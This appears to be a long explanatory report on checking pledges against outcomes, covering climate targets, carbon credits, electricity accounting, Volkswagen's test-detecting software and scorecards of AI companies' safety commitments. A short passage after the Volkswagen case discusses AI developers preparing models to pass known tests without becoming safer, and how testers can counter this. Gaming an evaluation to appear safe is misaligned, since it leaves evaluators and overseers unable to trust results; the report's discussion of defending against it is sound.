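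The new pathway is also harder to achieve. It requires average cuts of 5.7% a year between 2025 and 2035, whereas the earlier benchmark required 5.0% a year from 2019. It also depends on removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, roughly eight years of current emissions. UNEP considers it uncertain whether anyone can remove that much. Every five years of delay adds about 0.1°C to peak warming.

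The implementation gap can also shrink because pledges get worse. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) projected warming of 2.3–2.5°C under the pledges and 2.8°C under current policies, a difference of 0.3 to 0.5°C. A year later, projected warming under current policies was still 2.8°C, but weaker pledges had reduced the difference to 0.2°C.

Hindustan Times reports that UNEP attributes the worse outlook to the United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement. When a country withdraws, its target no longer counts towards the pledged total, and nobody can record the country as missing it. The United States withdrew publicly, unlike the companies that quietly stopped reporting on their 2020 targets.

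### G20 members and their 2030 targets

UNEP also assesses the G20's members, because global totals don't show which governments are keeping their promises. Without the African Union, these members produce 76% of global emissions. In 2025 UNEP judged that seven members were likely to meet their unconditional 2030 targets with existing policies and that nine were off track or uncertain, according to Japan Beyond Coal's *UN “Emissions Gap Report 2025”*. A few had narrowed their implementation gaps enough to bring their targets within reach, but no member had strengthened its 2030 target.

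Rogelj wrote that many countries still needed stronger policies in 2026 to meet their 2030 and 2035 pledges, and that those on track typically had targets they would beat by a wide margin on current trends.

In June 2026, Elliott and two colleagues at the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, made a separate count using the progress reports that governments must now submit every two years under the Paris Agreement. They found that five G20 members were heading towards their 2030 targets and nine needed to cut emissions faster.

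For the two counts, UNEP projected where existing policies will lead, while Elliott and colleagues extended recent emissions trends, in most cases those from 2018 to 2022. These trends don't reflect the effects of later laws, and they include the pandemic, when emissions fell for reasons unrelated to climate policy. For Brazil and Russia, whose emissions vary a lot from year to year, Elliott and colleagues used ten years of data.

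The governments' own reports are difficult to compare. Canada listed 448 policies, Brazil listed seven that it described as its most effective, and Argentina, Russia and Saudi Arabia listed none. Members described 88% of the policies they listed as "implemented", but Elliott thinks this is because they were more likely to mention policies already under way. Only 14 members estimated the effect of any of their policies, and none did so for all of them.

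Even the emissions figures need checking. Türkiye reported one figure for 2022 in its emissions inventory and another in its account of progress, and told UN reviewers that the inventory was correct. Argentina and South Korea use different methods to calculate progress towards their targets than they use for their inventories. South Africa subtracts emissions caused by natural disturbances. Such adjustments can be legitimate, but an evaluator who takes the target from one document and the emissions from another may misjudge a country's progress.

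### Easy targets

A government can be on track to meet its pledge because it promised very little. Elliott gives Russia, Türkiye and Indonesia as examples. Russia promised to keep its 2030 emissions below 70% of their 1990 level, but the collapse of Soviet industry had already cut them that far in the 1990s. Türkiye and Indonesia set their targets against a projection of what they would emit without climate policies, so a higher projection makes the target easier to meet.

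Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes a year and projects that its emissions would double by 2030 if it did nothing. It promises to emit 40% less than the projection, or 120 million tonnes. Its government can announce a 40% cut while allowing emissions to rise by 20%. If existing policies will hold emissions to 110 million tonnes, the country will beat its target without doing anything new.

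Easy targets can also hide other countries' failures. Suppose a second country has promised to emit no more than 50 million tonnes but is heading for 60 million. The two countries have promised a total of 170 million tonnes and are heading for 170 million, so their combined implementation gap is zero, even though the second will miss its target.

Climate Action Tracker, a group of researchers who assess national climate policies, avoids this problem. According to its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026), the group uses the policy projection in place of any 2030 or 2035 target weaker than what current policies would deliver. In the example, the first country's target would count as 110 million tonnes, the combined target would fall to 160 million, and the second country's shortfall of 10 million would reappear.

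A count of countries on track to meet their targets therefore reflects both how reliably countries keep their pledges and how modest those pledges are. To separate the two, an evaluator has to estimate what each country would have emitted without its target, a difficulty researchers also face with companies' pledges. Some modest targets may be honest forecasts by governments that dislike overpromising, but meeting them is still weak evidence of commitment.

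### The credibility of distant targets

Many governments have promised to reach net-zero emissions around the middle of the century. It is too early to know whether they will, but outsiders can check whether they have started. In the 2023 *Science* article *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk*, Rogelj and colleagues graded 35 net-zero targets on whether they were legally binding, whether the government had published a credible plan for reaching them, and whether existing policies were expected to bring emissions down over the following decade.

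About 90% of the net-zero targets received lower or much lower confidence ratings, including those of China and the United States. The European Union, the United Kingdom and New Zealand were among the few to receive higher ratings. The researchers projected that warming in 2100 would be below 2°C if every government met its target, but around 2.5°C if only the credible targets were met and other countries continued with current policies.

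Climate Action Tracker's November 2026 projections, which add one kind of promise at a time, show a similar pattern.

| What governments do | Projected warming in 2100 |
|---|---|
| Continue current policies | 2.7°C |
| Meet their 2030 and 2035 targets | 2.6°C |
| Also meet binding long-term targets they have submitted | 2.1°C |
| Meet every target they have announced, including net zero | 1.9°C |

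Projected warming falls by 0.8°C between the first row and the last, and 0.7°C of that depends on targets for after 2035. Those targets carry a high risk of time inconsistency, because most of the expense will fall on later governments. The near-term targets are easier to enforce but would hardly change projected warming.

The grading criteria cannot predict what the next government will do. New Zealand had one of the more credible targets in 2023, but three years later Climate Action Tracker said that it, the United States and Canada were rolling back climate action at a "staggering level". A law makes it harder to abandon a target quietly, but a parliament can amend the law or neglect the policies needed to comply with it. Evaluators should therefore treat the grades as a description of what a government has done so far, and update them after each election or major change of policy.

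### How uncertain the projections are

UNEP's estimate of 2025 emissions has a margin of error of 5.5 billion tonnes either way, about a third of the 2035 ambition gap. Total emissions seem to have fallen by 0.1 billion tonnes from 2024, far too little for UNEP to tell whether they are rising or falling. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels rose by between 0.4% and 1.1%, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), but a fall of about 0.5 billion tonnes in emissions from land use offset the increase. That fall was partly due to fewer wildfires, for which governments deserve little credit.

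The pathways are also uncertain. Models meet the 1.5°C goal with cuts of 30% to 60% by 2035. Even if governments delivered their pledges in full, emissions would be about 9 billion tonnes above the least demanding of these pathways, so the pledges clearly fall short of 1.5°C, although the exact size of the gap is uncertain. Whether they fall short of 2°C is less clear, because the models' cuts for that goal range from 9% to 51% and the pledged cuts of 11–15% fall within that range. But a pathway that cuts less by 2035 generally has to cut faster afterwards or remove more carbon dioxide from the air.

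Temperature projections have even wider ranges. Climate Action Tracker's central estimate for current policies is 2.7°C, with a range from 2.2°C to 3.4°C. This 1.2°C range is six times the 0.2°C difference between UNEP's two projections. Comparing pledges with policies still has some value because much of the uncertainty, such as how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide, affects both projections in the same way.

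UNEP and Climate Action Tracker arrive at similar temperatures, but not independently, because UNEP's 2026 report uses Climate Action Tracker's data from the year before.

Estimates of how much the pledges themselves would cut emissions also differ. UNEP estimated a cut of 11–15% by 2035, but six days later, on 27 October 2026, another UN report estimated that the latest pledges would cut emissions by only 6%, according to Muser Press' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026). Such estimates can differ when analysts use different base years, cover different countries or treat conditional promises differently, so readers need to know all three to interpret a percentage cut.

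Small year-to-year changes in projected warming call for particular caution. UNEP's projections fell by 0.3°C between its 2024 and 2025 reports, but a change in method accounted for a third of the drop, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. Climate Action Tracker's estimate of warming under current policies rose from 2.6°C to 2.7°C in 2026, and it attributes most of the rise to updated data and refined projections rather than new policies.

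### Whether the pledges have helped

The outlook has improved since governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, when projected warming under existing policies was mostly between 3°C and 4°C. UNEP credits the agreement with a key role in lowering projected warming and encouraging renewable energy, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* (2025). Emissions growth has slowed from 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year over the past decade. Solar and wind power have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts.

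Some policies have had measurable effects. UNEP reviewed more than 220 policy evaluations for its 2026 report, and those covering electricity found emissions 9% lower on average than they would have been without the policy, according to EconoTimes' *UNEP Finds Electricity Policies Cut Emissions 9% as Pledges Lag* (2026). The Daily Climate's *US and India lead G20 in climate progress but challenges remain* describes an earlier estimate that policies G20 members had adopted since 2015 could reduce carbon dioxide emissions by 6.9 billion tonnes by 2030.

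It is much harder to show that pledges caused the policies. Solar panels and batteries became far cheaper over the same period, and some governments would have promoted them for that reason alone. Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement, so researchers have no comparable group of non-members to use as a control. A pledge could plausibly help by giving campaigners and officials a target to cite, and survey experiments suggest that membership of the agreement raised American support for emissions policies. These are reasons to think that pledges contributed, but they don't show how much.

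The improvement has also slowed, and some of it is fragile. Climate Action Tracker judges that collective action has essentially stalled for five years. Governments had submitted a new round of climate plans before the 2025 report came out, but UNEP's executive director said these "barely move the needle" (Tandon and Keating, 2025, in *UNEP*). The largest reductions in the earlier G20 analysis were American and depended on the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidised clean energy, but the United States has since rolled back much of its climate policy.

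Over the past decade, emissions fell in 63 countries by a combined 1.8 billion tonnes and rose in 124 others by a combined 7.2 billion. Some of the increases came from poor countries whose people use little energy, so rising emissions are not by themselves evidence of a broken promise. Whether a country broke its promise depends on what it pledged.

### The Aichi biodiversity targets

Governments have also missed collective targets on nature. In 2010, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity met in Japan's Aichi prefecture and agreed on 20 targets for 2020, such as at least halving the rate of natural habitat loss. *Global Biodiversity Outlook 5* (2020), a review by the convention's secretariat, found that the world had fully met none of the targets and partly met six.

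One of the six targets called for governments to protect 17% of land and 10% of coastal and marine areas. Governments reached or came close to both percentages, depending on which areas count as protected. But the target also required them to choose areas important for biodiversity and manage them effectively. The secretariat found much less progress on these requirements, which an evaluator who looked only at the percentages would have missed. A government can designate a park by publishing a map, but it needs rangers and money every year to manage it.

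The national reports show how a collective target can fail while many countries report success. Governments said they were on track to meet or exceed 37% of their national targets. But only 23% of those targets matched the Aichi targets well in scope and ambition, and about a tenth both matched them and were on track. The world therefore had both an ambition gap and an implementation gap, much as it does on climate.

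The Aichi targets did not divide the work among countries, so nobody could say which governments had broken the promise to halve habitat loss. The collective failure is poor evidence about any one government's sincerity, since even a country that did its full share would have been part of it. It is better evidence about the design of the promise, because when a target has no national shares, each government can leave the expensive part to others without visibly breaking its word.

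In December 2022, governments replaced the Aichi targets with the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework, which has 23 targets for 2030. The best known is to protect 30% of the world's land and sea. Countries were supposed to submit revised national plans by the convention's next conference, in Cali, Colombia, in late 2024. By the end of that meeting, 44 of the 196 parties had submitted a plan, and 119 had submitted at least some national targets.

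The new framework still lets each country choose its own contribution, but it requires governments to report in 2026 and 2029 using a common set of headline indicators. Governments reporting on the Aichi targets could largely choose their own measures. Common indicators make it easier to compare countries and to notice when national targets add up to less than the global one, but they do not oblige any government to make up the difference.

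## Checking reported results against physical measurement

Companies calculate most of their reported emissions rather than measuring them. They multiply the fuel and electricity they use by standard factors, then subtract whatever the accounting rules allow. A company can therefore follow the rules and report a large cut while the same amount of carbon dioxide enters the air. Outsiders can sometimes detect the discrepancy by measuring something physical, such as the area of cleared forest in satellite images or the gases in a car's exhaust.

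### How a baseline creates carbon credits

A carbon credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide that a project has removed from the air or kept out of it. A company that buys a credit can use it to offset a tonne of its own emissions. Many credits come from REDD+ projects, which aim to reduce emissions by protecting tropical forests.

Nobody can observe the clearing that a project prevented, so its developer sets a baseline, an estimate of how much forest people would have cleared without the project. In the first generation of REDD+ projects, developers chose a reference area, measured past clearing there and used it to predict future clearing. Certifiers such as Verra, the largest, then issued credits for the difference between the baseline and the actual clearing.

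Suppose a project's baseline is 1,000 hectares of clearing a year, and clearing a hectare releases 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide. People clear 200 hectares, so the project receives 320,000 credits (800 × 400). But similar forests without a project lose 300 hectares a year. The project therefore saved 100 hectares, or 40,000 tonnes. It would have received the other 280,000 credits even if it had done nothing, because the baseline was too high.

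An airline that bought all the credits could report offsetting 320,000 tonnes of emissions, although 280,000 of those tonnes would still be warming the climate. If it bought the credits in good faith, this would be means-ends decoupling, because the airline carried out its policy but the policy did little to achieve the goal.

### What happened in the forests

West, Wunder and colleagues (2023), in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work*, tested the baselines of REDD+ projects in six countries. For each site, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of unprotected areas that had lost forest at a similar rate before the project began. They compared later clearing there with clearing at the project site. Because the researchers observe both areas over the same years, the synthetic control reflects events that a baseline set in advance would miss,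 such as a change of government policy.

In the study's preprint, only six of the 26 sites showed some evidence of less clearing than their controls. The results were best in Peru, where half the sites had significantly reduced clearing, and the researchers found no benefit in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Tanzania or Zambia. Eighteen projects had published enough data to calculate credits. Their developers had expected up to 89 million credits by 2020, of which about 5.5 million, or 6.2%, would have represented real reductions. The figure was 6.1% in the version published in *Science*, according to Third World Network's *Study suggests that carbon offset projects not as beneficial as claimed* (2024). Buyers had already used 14.6 million credits from these projects to offset their emissions.

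West and colleagues suggested that developers may have misjudged future clearing, kept outdated baselines, or inflated baselines to sell more credits. Their comparison shows that the credits were wrong, but it cannot distinguish between these explanations, so it does not establish that anyone lied.

Verra (2023) replied that the study covered only 24 of its 93 registered projects and that synthetic controls ignore local causes of deforestation. Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) made more detailed criticisms in *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*. One of them sat on a Verra advisory group, but their objections can be checked. For example, West and colleagues had compared a rainforest project in the Congo with four control areas, three of which were mainly savanna.

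Mitchard and colleagues also showed how errors in satellite data can hide a project's success. If the data detect a share *d* of real clearing and wrongly mark a share *f* of standing forest as cleared, the measured difference between two equally large areas is the true difference multiplied by (*d* − *f*). In wet tropical forest, with a *d* of 83% and an *f* of 0.2%, the data would understate a project's benefit by 17%. In drier parts of Africa, where one study found a *d* of 19% and an *f* of 8%, they would understate it by 89%. The critics also found two calculation errors, but correcting them raised the share of real credits only from 6.1% to 9.8%.

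Later research answered some of these objections. Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, including West, combined six evaluations of 44 projects in *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (2026). Together, the projects had claimed 10.7 times as much avoided deforestation as the evaluations supported, with an uncertainty range of 5.4 to 26.5. Nine large projects accounted for much of the excess, and the rest claimed about four times the supported amount.

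To test the complaint about satellite data, Swinfield and colleagues compared a global dataset with the projects' own measurements. The global data showed more clearing inside the projects, with a median of 0.26% a year against 0.17%. Mitchard and colleagues had criticised a different dataset, but evaluations using this one also found too many credits. The reference areas were a more likely cause, because they were easier to reach than the project areas and had less forest to begin with, both signs of a higher risk of clearing.

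*Unobserved confounders cannot explain over-crediting in avoided deforestation carbon projects* (Guizar-Coutiño, Nicholson and colleagues, 2026) tested Verra's objection about local causes by asking how strong an unmeasured cause would have to be to make the projects' claims correct. The strongest measured cause was how easily people could reach the forest. Even if the study had missed a cause three times as strong, 6 of the 23 projects it examined would still have claimed too much. Five of the 23 had claimed less than they achieved.

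Many of the projects probably protected forests. In the combined evaluations, 36 of the 44 lost less forest than their controls, although the difference was statistically significant for only 12. A project can therefore deserve a donation from somebody who wants to save a forest, even if its credits do not justify a company's claim to have cancelled its emissions.

### Other kinds of credit

The problem extends beyond forests. In *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (2024), Probst, Toetzke and colleagues combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, using only studies that compared projects with a credible estimate of what would otherwise have happened. The projects and methods they covered had produced 972 million credits, about a fifth of all those issued, and 812 million of these credits probably did not represent real emission reductions.

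| Type of project | Share of credits representing real reductions |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas | 68% |
| Avoiding deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Distributing efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | None detected |
| Improved forest management in the United States | None detected |

The reasons differed by type of project. Chinese wind farms that sold credits were no less financially viable than those built without credits, so investors would probably have built them anyway. American landowners tended to enrol forests they were already logging less than the regional average. Because that average served as the baseline, they could earn credits without changing anything.

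In an experiment in India, researchers randomly gave efficient stoves to 96 of 187 households. Firewood use did not fall significantly, and 40% of the households with new stoves kept using their old ones. A count of delivered stoves would have made the project look like a success.

The overall estimate of about 16% is uncertain. The true share could be higher, because Probst and colleagues counted wind power and forest management as zero when the studies found no statistically significant reductions, which does not prove that there were none. It could also be lower, because most of the studies checked for only some of the possible errors. The forest estimate averages very different results, 8% from West's studies and 42% from another group's.

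### Reforms to the credit market

In November 2023, Verra published a method, VM0048, that stops developers of projects to reduce deforestation from setting their own baselines. Independent data providers now estimate how much forest will be cleared across a whole country or state and divide that amount among the projects there. Calyx Global's *VM0048 after two years* (2026) estimates that 15 established Brazilian projects would receive about 40% fewer credits on average under the new method. Calyx Global sells ratings of carbon credits, so it has a commercial interest in the market.

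A 40% reduction may not be enough. The average project in Swinfield and colleagues' study had claimed about four times what it should have, and after such a cut it would still claim about 2.5 times what it should. The two estimates cover different projects, so this comparison is rough. Developers also still choose how much carbon to assume per hectare and monitor the clearing in their own projects.

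Some developers avoided the new method by requesting verification before they had to use it. Of five Peruvian projects seeking verification in April 2026, only three were going to use the new baselines. An evaluator who knew only that Verra had changed its rules would have overestimated how much the credits had improved.

Swinfield and colleagues recommend issuing credits only after measuring what happened in comparable forests. Verra's forest management method already does something similar by using continuously updated baselines. Verra (2025) announced the first credits under that method to carry a quality label from an industry oversight body, but only 18,326 of them.

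Better baselines cannot guarantee that the carbon stays in the trees. *The Rimba Raya REDD project has been severely burned* (Lang, 2026) reports that fires in 2026 burned more than a quarter of Rimba Raya, a large Indonesian offset project.

### Clean electricity on paper

A company's "scope 2" emissions are those from producing the electricity and heat it buys. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which sets the most widely used accounting rules, requires companies to calculate these emissions in two ways. The location-based figure uses the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based figure uses the emissions of the electricity sources the company has paid for through contracts or certificates.

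A power plant receives a renewable energy certificate for each megawatt-hour of renewable electricity it produces and can sell the certificate separately from the electricity. Suppose a factory uses 100,000 megawatt-hours on a grid that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour. Its location-based emissions are 40,000 tonnes. If it buys 100,000 certificates from an old Norwegian dam, its market-based emissions are zero. The dam would have run anyway, and the power stations near the factory burn as much coal and gas as before.

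In a 2022 study, Bjørn, Matthews and colleagues examined how renewable energy certificates affected the reported emissions of 115 companies with approved climate targets. The companies reported that their emissions from purchased energy fell by 31% between 2015 and 2019. When the researchers excluded certificates that had probably not led to more renewable power, the fall was about 10%. Most of that smaller fall came from grids becoming cleaner, while the companies' own electricity use increased.

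The calculation depends on a judgement about which certificates help to get new power plants built. Bjørn and colleagues accepted those that came with power purchase agreements, in which a company promises to buy electricity from a particular plant for ten years or more. Such a contract can help a developer borrow the money to build the plant. Ordinary certificates are usually too cheap, and their prices too unpredictable, to affect whether a plant is built.

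The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which approves companies' climate targets, replied in *Addressing the challenges of scope 2 emissions reporting* (2022) that its approach followed the Greenhouse Gas Protocol. This was correct but did not answer the criticism, which was of the Protocol's rules.

Stricter rules would change the verdict on many companies. Bjørn, Lund and Brander (2025), in *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets*, recalculated the results of 206 companies, counting only certificates from nearby, recently built plants with power purchase agreements. The share of companies behind on their targets rose from 28% to 50%. Their combined reported reduction fell only from 21% to 17%, so many companies must have been close to the threshold for being on track.

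The SBTi has since changed its standard. According to *Understanding Scope 2 in the Updated Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0* (2026), companies that set emissions targets for electricity must base them on location-based emissions. Companies whose electricity demand is growing fast, such as data centre operators, cannot set a target for their share of clean electricity instead, because that share can rise while emissions rise. Companies can still use certificates to show progress, but the certificates must generally come from plants that are no more than 15 years old and could plausibly supply the company with electricity.

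### Google, Microsoft and their data centres

In 2020 Microsoft promised to be "carbon negative" by 2030, which means removing more carbon than it emits. It planned to cut its emissions by more than half and remove the rest. Google aims to halve its emissions from 2019 levels by 2030 and to run on carbon-free electricity at every hour. Both companies have since built many data centres, partly to train and run AI models.

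Microsoft's emissions rose from 16.2 million tonnes to 20.3 million in its 2025 financial year, about 58% above the 2020 baseline, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft promised to be carbon negative. Its emissions just jumped 25%*. *Microsoft's emissions surged 25% in 2025 during data center boom* (Day, 2026) attributes the increase to new construction, but a change in purchasing also contributed. Microsoft paused buying certificates from existing renewable plants, according to S&P Global (2026), and its market-based electricity emissions rose tenfold to 13% of the total.

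These figures imply that electricity emissions rose by about 2.4 million tonnes, more than half of the total increase of 4.1 million. Some of that rise must reflect greater electricity use, but much of it was probably already there in earlier years, when certificates kept it out of the market-based total. Microsoft's record looks worse partly because the company gave up a weak form of accounting, which made its figures more accurate. Comparing only the two totals would therefore overstate how much its conduct worsened in 2025.

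The *Schedule of Select Environmental Metrics* from Alphabet, Google's parent company, puts Google's 2025 emissions from electricity at 15.1 million tonnes by the location-based method and 2.8 million by the market-based method. Google counts the market-based figure towards its target. On that basis, its operational emissions fell by 2% while its electricity use grew by 37%, according to *Google’s Environmental Report Splits the AI Story in Two*.

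Neither figure shows exactly what Google's purchases did for the climate. The location-based method gives a company no credit for a wind farm that exists because of its contract, while the market-based method can give full credit for a plant that would have run anyway. ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”* reports that Google signed contracts for more than 12 gigawatts of new clean energy in 2025. If those plants would not otherwise exist, the market-based figure reflects some real emissions reductions. An evaluator would have to examine the contracts to find out.

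Google's total emissions still rose because supply-chain emissions, which make up about 80% of the total, grew by 25%. The growth came mainly from manufacturing AI hardware and from Asian suppliers whose grids rely heavily on fossil fuels. Building data centres produced about 2.3 million tonnes, a fifth of the supply-chain emissions that Google counts towards its target. ESG Dive reports that Google leaves out some purchases it considers peripheral to its business, so even this total depends on what Google chooses to include.

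The expansion of data centres therefore explains most of Google's reported increase, but perhaps less than half of Microsoft's. AI's share is harder to determine, because the same buildings also handle search, email and ordinary cloud storage.

Google responds that its AI infrastructure is growing faster than electricity grids are becoming cleaner, and that its progress will not be linear. In *A milestone achievement in our journey to carbon negative*, Microsoft says it has contracted 40 gigawatts of new renewable power since 2020, of which 19 are operating. It estimates that these purchases reduced its reported electricity emissions by 25 million tonnes. Such contracts are better evidence of effort than certificates from old dams, but actual emissions may not have fallen by the same amount.

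Both companies could have allowed for growth by promising to reduce emissions per unit of computing, but they chose totals instead.

### Volkswagen and the official test

The companies that bought weak credits and certificates mostly followed the rules, but Volkswagen used an official test to hide that its cars broke emissions rules. From 2009, it sold "clean diesel" cars in the United States that met strict limits on nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, whenever regulators tested the cars. In the standard laboratory test, a car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds.

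The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to measure the emissions of diesel cars on the road. The university's engineers put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them through Californian cities, on motorways and in the mountains. In the results they published in 2014, a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, stayed at or below the limit on most routes.

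The BMW's results made it unlikely that faulty equipment or demanding roads had caused the high readings. Both Volkswagens had also passed the standard test in a Californian government laboratory. The engineers had found a large difference between the laboratory and the road but did not know the cause.

Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and in December 2014 it began recalling cars for a software update. Californian regulators tested updated cars in 2015 and found that emissions were still too high. The regulators kept asking for an explanation, and American authorities refused to approve the next year's diesel models without one. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its software could recognise a test.

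The software detected laboratory tests using clues such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. It ran the emissions controls fully during a test and reduced them on the road. About 11 million cars worldwide contained such software. More frequent laboratory tests would only have produced more passes. The road tests exposed the deception because the software had not been designed to recognise them, and the European Union later added road tests to its approval process.

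Measurement alone did not prove that Volkswagen had intended to cheat. Many manufacturers' diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory, sometimes because engineers had tuned them to the test without hiding anything illegal. Regulators established the cause in Volkswagen's case only through persistence and the company's admission.

### What outsiders cannot measure

Researchers could check these claims because forests are visible from space and exhaust gases can be measured outside the car. They could then compare their measurements with a legal limit or a published number of credits. Most safety commitments provide neither a physical outcome that outsiders can measure nor a definite figure to compare it with. No instrument can measure whether an AI developer has the "adequate" safeguards it promised, and capability tests are often ambiguous enough for the developer and its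 critics to interpret the same result differently.

Some conduct also takes place entirely inside the company. Outsiders can test a model once it is public, but they cannot see whether staff protected its weights during training or ignored a warning before release. A promise to halt development in dangerous circumstances may go untested for years because those circumstances have not arisen.

Volkswagen's case suggests one precaution for the parts of AI safety that outsiders can test. A developer that knows a test in advance can prepare a model to pass it without making the model safer in ordinary use. Independent testers can reduce this risk by keeping some tests secret and varying the conditions. They would still need the developer to state in advance which results it would consider unacceptable, as the law did for nitrogen oxides.

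## Scorecards and outside reviews of AI companies

Some researchers have scored AI companies on what they publish about their safety work. More recently, a few developers have let outside evaluators see internal systems and documents.

### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. The commitments did not define what would count as keeping them, so the researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators that followed the original wording. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own public documents showed that it had met it, and 0 otherwise. The researchers used documents available by the end of 2024 and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

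The commitment to protect model weights, for example, had three indicators: whether a company keeps the weights in a secure environment, runs a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three, Amazon and Google each met one, and the other eleven companies met none. Together the 16 companies earned 8 of a possible 48 points, or 17%.

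A company's overall score is the share of the 30 indicators it met. OpenAI met 25 and came first with 83%. It missed the indicators on insider threats, empowering its trust and safety team, helping citizens understand AI, and reporting its model's limitations and appropriate uses. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple met four indicators and came last with 13%. The average was 53% (52% in another version of the paper).

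| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and tracing AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 7 | 64% |
| Researching risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing safety information | 4 | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
| Helping to address society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% |

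The watermarking result is inflated because the researchers gave full marks to the half of the companies that did not develop audio or image models. Those marks were worth four of the 30 points, or 13 percentage points of the overall score. By contrast, some companies that largely do not develop models scored zero for not showing how they protect model weights.

Small differences between companies' scores mean little. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, but two people guessing would have agreed on about half. The whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. That is about seven disputed indicators per company, while OpenAI finished only one indicator ahead of Anthropic.

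Public reporting has seven indicators and counts for more than twice as much as protecting model weights. If each commitment counted equally, the average would fall to 49% and Microsoft would overtake Google. The paper's text gives Palantir zero for protecting model weights, but a table gives it 100%. Using the 100% figure raises the industry average for that commitment from 17% to 23%.

The scores do not measure how much the commitments changed companies' conduct. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. The same selection problem complicates studies of environmental programmes. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, but they would probably have done so without the commitments, to attract customers.

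### Disclosure treated as conduct

Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything about their conduct. On the other seven, a company could do everything it had promised, tell nobody and score zero. The study therefore measures whether companies publicly showed that they kept their promises, and a low score does not prove that they broke them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it reasonable to expect public evidence for such prominent public commitments.

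A zero on a scorecard of public disclosures is weak evidence that a company isn't doing the work if companies that do it rarely publish it. Suppose 50 of 100 companies run a programme to detect insider threats, 10 of them describe it publicly, and no company falsely claims to have one. The other 90 score zero, although 40 of them have a programme. A zero should therefore lower an outsider's estimate of the chance that a company has a programme only from 50% to 44%. A zero for reporting a model's capabilities would be much stronger evidence, because every company in the study published them.

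Companies have some good reasons to withhold information. A detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help somebody steal them, and some information belongs partly to governments or other companies. But at least one company met each of the three indicators on weights, so the others could probably disclose something without making theft easier.

Counting nondisclosure as failure also gives companies a reason to disclose. In Lyon and Maxwell's model of greenwash, a firm with a good reputation may withhold its results because investors assume they are good. A scorecard that gives no credit for undisclosed work removes this advantage, at least among people who rely on the score.

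Companies could publish relevant information and still not earn a point. Meta said it had kept the promise to share safety information by releasing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for sharing beyond what a company makes public. Salesforce pointed to its rewards for reporting security flaws but did not specify that they covered its AI systems, and it also got no credit.

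In other cases the researchers were lenient, because they had decided to credit a constructive step even if the company was doing something contradictory elsewhere. Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with two child safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting child sexual exploitation there. The researchers had little choice but to score this way, because "protecting children" is too vague to show how much harm would outweigh a constructive step.

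### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on how safely they operate, whether or not they promised to. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, including model cards, research papers, benchmark results and records of incidents. It also sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then graded each company in each area from A+ to F. The institute averaged their grades, counting an A+ as 4.3 and an F as 0.

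| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Average | Safety frameworks | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | D | F |
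| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | F | D- | F |

"Existential safety" covers companies' plans and research for preventing AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. Every company did badly on it, including those that warn about the danger most often.

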